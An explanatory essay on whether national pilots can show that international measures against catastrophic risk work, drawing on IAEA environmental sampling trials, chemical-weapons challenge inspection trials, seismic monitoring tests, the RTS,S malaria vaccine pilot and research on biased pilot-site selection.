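# Can pilots in a few countries guide the global adoption of policies against catastrophic risk?

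## What does it mean to pilot an international recommendation in a few countries?

A national pilot is a time-limited trial of a policy measure that one or a few countries run so that others can learn from it before deciding whether to adopt the measure. Governments often pilot policies at home by trying a new benefit or a new kind of court order in some towns and extending it to the rest if it works. In a national pilot, the whole country tries an international recommendation, which is a measure, binding or not, that an international body, a treaty process or an expert panel asks governments to adopt. The countries that try the measure, usually volunteers, are the pilot countries.

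Recommendations of this kind tend to come in lists. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, sets out ten policy priorities for artificial intelligence in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. They include clearer liability rules and adequate risk management procedures. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, wrote a longer list for national governments everywhere. It has 59 options, according to the University of Cambridge's *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*, and CSER's *Managing global catastrophic risks* sorts them under five headings, starting with better risk management practice.

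One government could pilot a public national risk register on its own. A risk register is a government's list of the dangers facing the country, usually with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each one is. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that democratic countries should publish substantial versions of theirs, withholding only highly sensitive content. The United Kingdom already does, while New Zealand keeps its register secret. Not every recommendation can be piloted this way. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, recommends that the G20 set up an intergovernmental task force on global catastrophic risk, which a few countries could not test at home.

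Global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm to people worldwide, but definitions differ on how much harm that takes. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* covers events that would significantly harm human civilization or set it back, without giving a number. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies. Boyd and Wilson name a loss of a tenth or more of humanity, or damage in the trillions of dollars. The T20 brief gives the loss of a quarter of humanity as its example. With about eight billion people alive, a tenth is 800 million deaths and a quarter is two billion. The COVID-19 pandemic killed far fewer people than either figure, but it did cost trillions of dollars, so it arguably counts under Boyd and Wilson's definition. The choice of definition matters when evaluating a pilot, because only a looser one provides a recent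 case to learn from.

### Pilots and what people mistake for them

*Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review for the Cabinet Office of the British government's pilots, gives the fullest official account of what makes a trial a pilot. It proposes keeping the word for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that ministers can still change in light of the results. Jowell found that civil servants also used it for schemes whose content was fixed from the outset, while some genuine trials had names like "pathfinder" and "trailblazer". Applied to countries, his definition requires that somebody decide in advance what to measure and what to compare it with, and that the governments meant to learn from the trial still have a decision to make.

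Early adoption often meets neither condition. In December 2022 the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these risks with the head of the federal emergency agency, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, urges other countries to follow the Act as a blueprint. Recchia and Belfield (2019), in *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss*, similarly commend Britain's all-hazard risk assessment, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. These may all be good institutions, but a report on the threats every ten years will not show whether the United States is better prepared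 than it would have been without the Act. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same indicators in the United States and in similar countries with no such law, starting before the Act took effect. Domestic pilots have had the same defect. PIRU, a British policy research unit, recalls that many of the pilots in Jowell's review were never evaluated, or had no influence because the decision came before the evaluators reported.

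A regulatory sandbox mainly tests a product, under relaxed rules, while a national pilot tests a rule. In a sandbox, a firm might bring a diagnostic program to the regulator, who lifts some requirements for a limited time and watches what happens. In a national pilot, the government is more likely to add a requirement than lift one. But people use these terms inconsistently. Miller (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, conducted ten interviews for the United Nations on public-sector technology projects and found that the meanings of "test", "sandbox", "pilot" and "deploy" varied between interviews. In his own scheme, a project moves from technical tests on historical data to sandboxing, then field piloting and finally deployment. "Field piloting" there means trying a system with live users, so "pilot" can also refer to testing a product.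 The UK Government's *Testing and piloting services guidance note* (2021) distinguishes a policy trial, which analyses the likely outcomes of different policy options, from a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a product or service could do what the buyer needs.

A readiness assessment surveys what a country has, such as laws, laboratories, trained staff and plans, without changing any of it. Boyd and Wilson's review of New Zealand is close to one. It describes a risk register that is said to contain 42 risks and is closed to public scrutiny, and a 2019 disaster strategy that focuses heavily on earthquakes and tsunamis and does not mention global catastrophic risk. The review is a useful baseline for a country thinking of volunteering for a pilot, but it does not show what publishing the register would change.

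In a simulation, officials work through an imaginary emergency. American law provides for a national program of such exercises to test preparedness plans. A simulation can include the catastrophe itself, which hopefully will not happen during a pilot. But the participants know that nobody will die and that no firm will lose money by following the rules, whereas a pilot binds real people who may have reasons to avoid complying.

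### Five claims that a pilot might support

Jowell distinguishes process pilots, which explore how to deliver a policy in practice, from impact pilots, which measure its effects. This division is too coarse for catastrophic risk, where a pilot might support any of five claims, listed below from easiest to hardest to establish.

1. The measure can be carried out. Administrative records from a single country may be enough here: the law passed, the office found staff, the costs were bearable. For a risk register, the records would show whether ministries delivered their estimates and whether a publishable version survived the security services' objections.

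2. People and institutions follow it. This needs a check by somebody independent, since anyone under a duty has an interest in appearing to comply.

3. It changes something measurable. Evaluators need the same indicator from before and during the trial, in the pilot countries and in others without the measure. They also need time. Jowell warns that some policies take years or even decades to show an effect, and that a short trial can create a false impression of failure.

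4. It lowers risk in the pilot country. Either the harm itself is frequent enough to count, or there must be good independent grounds for thinking that the thing measured drives the harm.

5. It would lower global risk if widely adopted. No pilot country can supply this evidence alone, because it depends on how other governments would carry out the measure and on what crosses borders when they do.

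A pilot can succeed on one claim and fail on the next. For example, a government could publish an excellent register on time, but ministries might never consult it. Past pilots stopped at different points on the list. Trial inspections held before arms-control agreements mainly tested whether inspectors could do the work and whether the inspected side cooperated. One vaccine pilot got as far as measuring risk in the pilot countries, because its evaluators counted deaths.

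### The counterfactual

The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this second outcome, the counterfactual, because a country cannot both publish its register and keep it secret in the same year. Evaluators therefore estimate it from a comparison group that goes without the measure but is otherwise as similar as they can make it.

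The British pilots in Jowell's review show how much the choice of comparison matters. For a scheme to help low-paid workers keep their jobs and earn more, the designers planned to assign the new services at random. If the groups are large enough, other influences on employment spread evenly across both, and the evaluators can reasonably attribute the remaining difference to the scheme. For the Education Maintenance Allowance, a payment to teenagers who stayed in education, the designers chose matched areas without the payment as the comparison. A trial of information packs for house sellers in Bristol, covering 159 privately owned homes and 30 new plots, had a weaker comparison because the evaluators used an earlier study of housing transactions. If cheaper borrowing had sped up the market in the meantime, they would have wrongly attributed the change to the packs.

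Countries make all of this harder. There are few of them, so chance balances the groups badly: if six countries are split at random into two groups of three, the three richest land together one time in ten. In practice pilot countries volunteer, and volunteers may be better run or already improving. A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (pilot countries after − pilot countries before) − (comparison countries after − comparison countries before)

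Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. It removes any fixed advantage that the volunteers had at the start, but it cannot correct for a difference in trends, because it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pilot. Measurements from several years before the pilot make that assumption easier to judge, but they cannot prove it.

### The policy-testing problem

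Even a very good comparison shows only how the measure worked in the pilot countries during the trial. Governments elsewhere want to know whether it would make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly if most of the world adopted it. The policy-testing problem is the difficulty of learning this from a few countries when the worst outcome does not occur during the trial. The problem consists of three gaps between what a pilot shows and what these governments want to know.

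One question is whether results from the pilot countries would hold in other countries (external validity). Officials have doubted this even over short distances. The Home Office tested court orders that sent drug-using offenders to treatment in three schemes in England and Wales, and judged them a success. The Scottish Executive, as Jowell recounts, still ran its own pilots in Glasgow and Fife, where agencies struggled to work together and some areas lacked suitable treatment facilities. If officials wanted a second trial within the same state, a result from Finland needs a good deal of support before anyone applies it to Bangladesh.

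A policy may also work differently in a few countries than it would in nearly all of them. Recchia and Belfield point out that action against catastrophic risks benefits everyone in the world, including future generations, while the costs are immediate, so each government is tempted to let others do the work. This creates a problem for measurement as well as politics. An effect of one country's policy on outcomes in another is called a spillover. When a pilot's benefits spill over, some may reach countries that evaluators aren't measuring, or reach the comparison countries and make the policy look less effective than it is. Some policies also achieve little until almost every country has joined. For example, a ban on a dangerous line of laboratory work offers little protection if the work moves to another country.

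The last gap is between what evaluators measure and the catastrophe itself. During a trial they nearly always have to use a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest, and this can mislead them. New Zealand had a pandemic plan before COVID-19, but by Boyd and Wilson's account it concentrated on influenza, and decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be the most effective measures. An evaluator who counted pandemic plans would have given New Zealand the top score and missed the measures that later saved lives. Boyd and Wilson also suspect that national risk registers omit almost all of the risk, because so much of the expected harm comes from a few extreme events. If they are right, a pilot could improve every entry in a country's register without reducing the largest risks.

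Domestic pilots mostly avoid the last two gaps. Officials who test a job scheme in six places can count the jobs that result, and extending the scheme to the rest of the country rarely changes what it is.

### An invented pilot of incident reporting

The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* holds that governments must track and understand AI incidents and hazards. Suppose three countries act on this for two years by legally requiring firms that run AI systems in hospitals, banks and power grids to report any serious malfunction to a national office within three days. The office then warns other firms. Three similar countries without the requirement serve as the comparison group, and researchers audit a sample of firms in all six, starting a year before the trial. The figures that follow are made up.

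The offices open on schedule and process 900 reports, so the measure can be carried out, at least by these three governments. It is less clear whether firms follow it, because they could have reported most of a small number of malfunctions or hidden most of a large number. To find out, the auditors read the sampled firms' own logs in the pilot countries. They find 200 malfunctions that the firms should have reported, of which the firms reported 140, a compliance rate of 70 per cent.

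The average time that firms take to repair a known fault also falls, from 60 days to 35 in the pilot countries. In the comparison countries it falls from 60 to 50, perhaps because the software improved everywhere. The estimated effect of the pilot is therefore 25 minus 10, or 15 days, rather than the 25 that the offices would have claimed without a comparison group.

Faster repairs should prevent some repeat accidents, and if those are common, the auditors can count them and report that everyday risk fell in the pilot countries. But no failure blacks out a whole country for weeks in either the pilot or the comparison countries, so counts can't show whether the duty made one less likely. To claim that it did, the evaluators would have to argue that large failures arise from the same faults as small ones, which engineers might reasonably dispute.

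The effect of worldwide adoption is even harder to estimate from the trial. When only three countries take part, a firm can move its riskiest systems abroad, but it has fewer places to move them as more governments join. National offices could also pool their reports, so that a fault found in one country is repaired in the others before it causes damage there. For both reasons, the trial may understate what the reporting duty would achieve. But it may also overstate the effect, because the next fifty governments may have no auditors to send, and firms that nobody checks could report many trivial faults and omit the serious ones.

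## What have earlier pilots settled before the world adopted a measure?

Several international measures went through trials before governments adopted them. The fullest records come from nuclear and chemical arms control, where states wanted to know what inspectors would see on their territory before agreeing to inspections. Those trials could not measure how many wars were averted, so a malaria vaccine pilot in three African countries, which counted deaths, is a useful benchmark for them.

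### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. In 1991 it learned that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that the agency was inspecting. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, put most of the blame for missing it on the rules, which in effect let inspectors visit only certain points in facilities that Iraq had declared and gave them little information about anything else.

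In November 1993, after some early fixes to the rules, the IAEA's secretariat set up Programme 93+2, a two-year study of whether a list of stronger measures was lawful, affordable and technically sound. The most important trials, which tested environmental sampling, had already begun. Between September 1993 and March 1995, teams collected river water, sediment, plants, soil and swipes around nuclear facilities in 11 countries (Rosenthal and colleagues count 12).

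A swipe is a piece of cloth that an inspector wipes over a surface. Any plant that handles uranium or plutonium sheds microscopic particles, which settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean off. A laboratory can pick out single particles and measure their isotopes, the heavier and lighter versions of the same element. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with 20 per cent must have been enriched. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and traces of the plutonium's decay show roughly when somebody separated it.

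Early inspections in North Korea had already shown how much swipe samples can reveal. North Korea had declared a single reprocessing campaign, and it allowed the IAEA to take swipes in the area where it finished its plutonium. The particles looked like the product of three separations, and some had a composition that matched no plutonium North Korea had declared, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview with an official who had worked on the programme, published by the American national laboratory PNNL.

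The IAEA still needed trials after that result and similar ones in Iraq. Its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, regarded the work in Iraq as a disarmament mission for the UN Security Council, which set no precedent for ordinary safeguards. Trials also mattered legally, because the standard safeguards agreement allows inspectors to use, besides the methods it lists, "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". If the secretariat could demonstrate that sampling was feasible, it could start using it without asking any state to sign anything new. Few international recommendations come with a clause that takes effect after a successful trial.

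In the trials, swipes were the best medium, partly because laboratories in different countries could handle them in the same way, which was harder with soil and vegetation. Water and soil also carried signatures of particular nuclear operations, in some cases several kilometres from the plant. In February 1995 the secretariat told the Board that sampling at or near a nuclear site could be a powerful tool for assuring that nothing undeclared was going on there. It drew no final conclusion about sampling at longer distances.

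The official in the PNNL interview described how these results reached the governments that had to decide. The secretariat first showed each host country the results from its own sites. It then put a summary in a large technical annex to the programme's final report and briefed the Board before the meeting. Any Board member could also read the full results in the official's office, and two members, the Iranian and the Israeli, did so.

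The Board endorsed the general direction of the programme in March 1995 but approved no particular measure. In May the secretariat presented proposals in two parts. The first part covered measures that it believed it could take under existing authority, including remote monitoring, the use of commercial satellite images, the analysis of published information, and swipes wherever inspectors already had access. Hans Blix, the director general, told the Board that he would go ahead with these measures rather than asking it to approve them. In June the Board took note of his plan and urged states to cooperate.

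The second part took another two years. It needed each state's consent because it gave inspectors information and access that the old agreements did not. The secretariat circulated a first draft of a new legal instrument in November 1995, and a committee of the Board began negotiating in July 1996. By the official's account, a session that October went so badly that an agreement looked unlikely. President Clinton then called Chancellor Kohl, the heads of the American and German delegations took compromises to the other governments, and by the end of January 1997 the committee had a text that nearly everybody could accept. The Board approved it on 15 May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. In approving it, the Board also accepted environmental sampling outside declared facilities.

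Rosenthal and colleagues report that 90 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had concluded a protocol by March 2009, and the IAEA now counts more than 140 states with one in force. That is a very good rate of adoption for a voluntary measure, but it is hard to say how much of it the trials explain. Rosenthal and colleagues credit American leadership, steady technical support from the secretariat, shared alarm about Iraq and North Korea, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves.

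The trials settled one of the five claims, that sampling can be carried out in many kinds of plant and with laboratories in several countries. They also came close to settling another, that sampling changes something measurable, namely what an inspector can detect. But teams sampled near known plants, so that laboratories could check whether the particles matched what the plant did. The trials therefore didn't show how often inspectors would miss an undeclared plant, where they would first need to know where to sample. Nobody measured whether a country under the new measures was less likely to build a bomb.

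Three disputes also outlasted the trials, including one over the cost of the whole system. A trial in a dozen countries can show what it costs to take and analyse a sample, but the total depends on how many inspections the agency drops in exchange. The secretariat told governments that the programme would be cost-neutral because savings on conventional inspections would eventually pay for the new work. The official in the PNNL interview called this a political decision that "could not be very well defended", and said that people recognised a few years later that it was unsustainable.

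Another dispute concerned dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons-related uses. The secretariat first raised the idea of using export information about them in 1994, and the United States strongly supported it. Western European governments objected that state-by-state reporting would clash with the free movement of goods inside the European Union, and feared that the list would keep growing. Late in the process the secretariat tried to add just four materials, including tritium and metallic beryllium, but Canada objected to tritium. The final lists contain no dual-use items, which the official regarded as the biggest remaining gap in safeguards. Swipe results could not have resolved this, because the governments were arguing about burdens on their industry. Brazil made a similar point about domestic suppliers. One of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred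 private companies, all of which might have become liable to inspection.

The third was what to do about a state that does not cooperate. Governments that host a trial have agreed to it, an extreme form of volunteer bias. In 1991, by contrast, Iraq's army stripped the country's nuclear sites, hauled the equipment into the desert, buried it and blew it up. Swipes could later link the wreckage to particular buildings, but only after somebody had dug it up. States that wanted to cooperate produced the people inspectors asked to interview, while Iraq did so slowly and painfully, although it had a legal duty to. North Korea reacted to the plutonium findings by refusing an inspection of two suspected waste sites and, in March 1993, announcing that it would leave the treaty. The sampling had worked, but the world still could not find out how much plutonium North Korea had. Iran, whose representative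 had read the full trial results, applied the protocol provisionally for some years and stopped in February 2021.

### Chemical inspections and seismic stations

Negotiators in Geneva spent the 1980s on a treaty to ban chemical weapons, and the hardest part was the challenge inspection. It would let any party to the treaty demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, at any time, and the other party could not refuse. A government could otherwise make nerve gas at an undeclared site, but the inspections might also bring foreign inspectors to a nuclear weapons store. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) also describes chemical companies' suspicion that rivals would use inspections for industrial espionage.

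Governments tested inspections at their own facilities. France inspected one of its army ammunition depots in June 1990 and concluded that it needed more trials. Canada inspected a pharmaceutical plant in Quebec and examined the risk to business secrets. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists further trial reports from Iran, New Zealand, Spain, Germany and the United States. It also lists joint trials by Canada and the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, and Poland and the Soviet Union. The 1992 edition adds Australia and Switzerland. These trials involved a wider range of countries than most pilots do, though nearly all of the countries were industrialised.

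The British trials are the easiest to follow. In November 1990, a defence minister told Parliament that his ministry had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). The inspections were meant to test whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its legitimate secrets, and to draw lessons for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government had sent its analysis to Geneva that July in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

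The first inspections went badly. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, writes that the inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch", and grew more frustrated when a building they had struggled to enter turned out to be empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more. The hosts had hidden as much as they could for as long as they could, as officials guarding secrets tend to, which made an innocent site look guilty. Cooper advised the British delegation, so he had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, but there is little reason to doubt such an unflattering account.

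The hosts then switched to a procedure the British called random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the visible bunkers. Staff covered the most sensitive features in those bunkers before letting anyone in, and the inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. The hosts used the same method at a site that designed and produced parts for nuclear weapons. They divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them, and covered objects that were too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, and according to Cooper even he could not work out what the building was for.

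Cooper claims that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. The arithmetic does not support quite so strong a claim. If inspectors pick 8 of 40 zones at random and a cheating host has hidden weapons in one of them, they will find the weapons only 20 per cent of the time. If the weapons take up five zones, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.69

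or about 69 per cent. Cooper may well be right that a government with something to hide would not accept such odds, but this is a judgement about how governments behave under pressure. The trials could not test it, because Britain had given up its chemical weapons decades earlier and the hosts had none to hide. They did measure how well an honest host could clear itself, and how much it would have to reveal in doing so. A fuller trial would have put dummy weapons in some of the bunkers and counted how many the inspectors found.

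The lessons nevertheless changed the treaty. Negotiators developed managed access, under which the inspected state may protect things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, found managed access already in the draft protocol, and reports that Britain regarded four of its trials at military sites as proof that even a nuclear weapons store could be inspected safely. The final treaty, which opened for signature in January 1993, lists techniques a state may use, including removing sensitive papers, shrouding equipment, logging off computers and random selective access. These are close to the list Cooper had published just over two years earlier.

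The trials contributed to the rules on confidentiality, but the debate had already begun. France had proposed a separate annex on the subject in 1989, before its own first trial. By 1991 the draft annex let a state label its information confidential, limited inspectors to collecting only what they needed, and required the staff of the future organisation to sign secrecy agreements. Negotiators were also considering four grades of information, from material fit for publication to material that could never leave the inspected site. Greco adds that several trial reports stressed how quickly inspectors and hosts solved problems over secrets when they got on well. A rule that made inspections less confrontational could therefore help as much as a rule about documents.

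The trials did not settle who would decide when inspectors and hosts disagreed. In 1991 Britain, despite having perhaps the most encouraging trial results, joined Australia, Japan and the United States in proposing that the inspected state have a veto over the boundary of the area to be searched. Greco also noticed that the American administration increasingly tended to prefer a limited right of refusal. The treaty as signed has no general right to refuse, though the inspected state has considerable control over what inspectors see once they arrive.

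No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997, so how the procedure works between hostile governments remains unknown. Specialists continued to study the trials instead. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (edited by Tucker, 2002), a volume of workshop proceedings, has a chapter on the British lessons. The trials had shown that such an inspection can be carried out without revealing much secret information. It is still a matter of opinion whether a guilty state would submit to one and whether the threat of one lowers the risk of chemical war. The experience did spread beyond chemical weapons. In April 1993 the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards suggested the managed access rules as a model for investigating possible undeclared nuclear sites, although India objected that the chemical treaty was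 still in its infancy.

Seismologists were better able to test their measure against real events. A group of scientific experts, working for the same conference in Geneva, ran three trials of a worldwide network to detect underground nuclear explosions, known as GSETT-1 to GSETT-3. In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged readings from about 75 stations over the telecommunications network that weather services use. In the spring of 1991, the stations sent full recordings of ground movement to four experimental data centres. The third trial began in January 1995 with one centre, near Washington, and was still running when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring system grew out of this trial. The network had earthquakes and mining blasts to detect every day, and France and China carried out nuclear tests during the third trial, so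 the experts could see what the stations picked up and what they missed. This was much stronger evidence of detection than anyone could have had for hidden uranium plants or nerve gas. Even so, the treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

### A vaccine pilot that counted deaths

Malaria kills several hundred thousand African children every year. RTS,S, developed by the drug company GSK with partners, was the first malaria vaccine to complete a large trial. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers gave it or a control vaccine to more than 15,000 children at 11 sites in seven African countries. Among children who had their first dose aged 5 to 17 months, four doses prevented 36 per cent of malaria episodes over about four years.

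This was a modest result for a vaccine, and it came with three worrying signals. In this age group, there were 21 cases of meningitis among the children who received RTS,S and one in a control group half the size. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also more common among the vaccinated. When researchers later looked at deaths by sex, they found that vaccinated girls had died at nearly twice the rate of girls in the control group, but they found no such pattern among boys. All three signals could have been due to chance, since the numbers were small, nobody had a convincing biological explanation, and comparing enough outcomes will turn up a few alarming differences.

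The European Medicines Agency gave the malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015. That October, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a pilot in a few countries before general use, and WHO adopted this position in January 2016. The advisers wanted to know whether the safety signals were real and whether ordinary clinics could deliver four doses, since the schedule required visits at ages when children had no other vaccinations due. They also wanted to know whether the vaccine saved lives. The earlier trial could not show this, because its participants had such good medical care that few died of malaria.

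WHO chose Ghana, Kenya and Malawi from the countries that had expressed interest. The evaluators divided the pilot regions into 158 areas and randomly assigned each to introduce the vaccine early or later. With this many areas, random assignment could make the two groups similar. The national immunisation programmes then gave the vaccine as they would any other, starting in Malawi and Ghana in April 2019 and in Kenya that September. The evaluators collected separate data on three of the five claims in a pilot of this kind. They surveyed households to measure coverage, tracked severe illness and side effects at 18 hospitals, and gathered village-level reports of deaths throughout the pilot areas.

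The areas still differed in how many children they had and how well they reported deaths. To deal with this, the evaluators compared children who were the right age to have received the vaccine with children who were too old or too young:

rate ratio = (events in eligible ages ÷ events in other ages, vaccine areas) / (events in eligible ages ÷ events in other ages, comparison areas)

In an invented example, the vaccine areas recorded 90 deaths among eligible children and 100 among the others, while the comparison areas recorded 200 in each group. The ratio of eligible to other deaths is 0.9 in the vaccine areas and 1 in the comparison areas, so the vaccine cut deaths among eligible children by 10 per cent. The comparison areas may have more deaths because more children live there, but this affects both age groups and cancels out.

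Kwaku Poku Asante and colleagues published the results of the first two years in the Lancet in 2024. By the end of April 2021 more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose. These were the main findings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the evaluators gave them:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did children receive three doses? | 66% in Ghana, 62% in Kenya, 62% in Malawi |
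| Meningitis, rate ratio | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) |
| Cerebral malaria, rate ratio | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) |
| Effect on deaths, girls relative to boys | 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21) |
| Reduction in hospital admissions for severe malaria | 32% (5% to 51%) |
| Reduction in deaths from all causes except injury | 9% (0% to 18%) |

The safety results are more reassuring about girls' deaths than about meningitis. The confidence interval for girls is narrow enough to rule out a doubling of their death rate. The wider interval for meningitis excludes an increase as large as the one in the earlier trial, but not one of 50 per cent, which would matter less because meningitis is rare. The effect on deaths was barely distinguishable from zero after two years, even though the evaluators had recorded over 13,000 deaths. In October 2023, with nearly four years of data, WHO put the reduction in deaths at 13 per cent.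 These figures cover all children of the right age in the vaccine areas, including the third or so who missed a dose, so they estimate the effect a health ministry could expect from introducing the vaccine.

Of the cases in this section, only the malaria vaccine pilot reached the fourth claim, lower risk in the places that adopted the measure. Its evaluation had to record thousands of deaths to detect a reduction of about a tenth. The pilot did not by itself show what would happen in countries with less malaria or weaker clinics, and WHO recommended the vaccine only for areas with moderate to high transmission. The vaccine has one advantage over an arms-control measure in gaining wider adoption, because a vaccinated child in Malawi gets most of the benefit whether or not Nigeria vaccinates anybody.

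WHO's advisers agreed in 2019 that WHO could recommend the vaccine before the pilot finished, once the safety data were good enough and the results on severe malaria were consistent with a benefit. The value of the fourth dose could be settled later. WHO recommended the vaccine on 6 October 2021, two years before the pilot ended. Critics still regard the process as far too slow, because six years had passed since the European opinion and children had kept dying of malaria in places where the vaccine might have saved some of them.

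The dates suggest that preparation caused more of the delay than observation did. WHO spent three and a half years after the advisers' recommendation raising money, selecting countries and preparing the evaluation before the first injection. The decision came two and a half years after that. Funding the pilot in advance could therefore have saved more time than accepting weaker evidence. How many more children an earlier decision would have reached is unclear, because doses were scarce. As late as 2023, only 18 million were available for twelve countries over the next three years, though GSK might have built more capacity if it had been sure of a market sooner.

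A separate dispute concerned consent. In February 2020 the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that parents in the pilot areas were not being told they were part of a study, or that the earlier trial had found more deaths among vaccinated girls. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist, called this a serious breach of international ethical standards, since the evaluators had assigned areas at random to answer open questions about safety, which most people would call research. WHO replied that the countries were introducing a vaccine their own regulators had authorised, that health workers gave parents information about it, and that parents consented by bringing a child for vaccination, as with any routine vaccine. Both descriptions were accurate. The pilot was useful to other governments because it ran under everyday conditions, and asking each family to sign a research form would have changed those conditions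 and probably lowered coverage. But the evaluators could have told parents about the safety signals without asking for a signature.

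## Will results from the pilot countries hold in other countries?

Results are more likely to hold in other countries for some measures than for others. A vaccine's effect depends mostly on children's immune systems, which are fairly similar across countries, but most international recommendations depend on ministries, courts and firms, which vary much more. National pilots can also mislead other governments because the pilot countries volunteer and the trial attracts money and attention that ordinary policies do not get.

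Too few countries have piloted measures against catastrophic risk for anyone to directly estimate the errors in applying their results to other countries. The best evidence comes from more ordinary policies, which researchers have studied in dozens or hundreds of places.

### Who volunteers

Opower, an American company, sends households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent in the first ten sites, but by only 1.26 per cent in the later ones. Predictions based on the first ten trials would have overestimated the later savings by about a third, even though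 those trials took place in different parts of the country.

The early trials were sound and included over 500,000 households. But utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to sign up first, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity and so could save the most.

The same thing can happen in medicine, with worse consequences. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After they went well, use of the operation nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

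Governments choose trial sites in much the same way. Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, identified 633 of these experiments from nearly 20,000 official documents. In 80.7 per cent of them, the chosen places were richer on average than the rest, compared with the roughly half expected from random choice, even though the government's own planning commission asks for representative sites.

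Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias to political careers. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion joined more experiments, and ministries assigned 29 per cent more experiments to a province after one of its former officials became minister. The sites were less representative when local governments could volunteer than when the central government assigned them. Ministries also understandably avoided places with recent unrest, but an organisation that recommends a measure against catastrophes would particularly want to know how it works in unstable places.

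A Chinese reform shows how pilots in unrepresentative places can mislead. The reform let counties deal directly with their provincial government on budgets instead of going through the prefecture, the level between them. The first rounds mostly took place in richer counties, whose economies then grew faster. Poorer counties did worse under the reform, and Wang and Yang project that its average effect across the whole country would have been about zero. The government extended the trial to many poorer counties in later rounds and never adopted the reform nationally.

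Pilots in volunteer countries can also make a measure look less effective than it would be elsewhere. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already run so many good programmes that one more adds little. A country with excellent laboratory inspectors might likewise gain less from a new biosafety rule than a country with none. Wang and Yang also cite research that found little selection bias among the American states that lead on new policies, or in trials of microcredit and cash transfers. It is hard to say whether a country's result is too high or too low without knowing why it volunteered. The direction of the bias is easier to judge in arms control, because the states that hosted the IAEA's sampling trials were cooperative, unlike the states that worried the agency.

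### Money and attention during the trial

Wang and Yang found that officials in China who took part in a successful policy experiment were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such benefit. Local governments therefore had a reason to make the policy work while the central government was watching. During an experiment they spent about 5 per cent more in the relevant policy area, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. When the same policies were adopted nationally, the other local governments did not raise their spending in this way.

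Wang and Yang present two pieces of evidence that the central government didn't fully allow for the extra effort. Some counties received windfalls from land sales during an experiment, for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. If a more ambitious local leader arrived partway through, the chance rose by about 7 points. For comparison, the government adopted 54 per cent of all the policies it tried.

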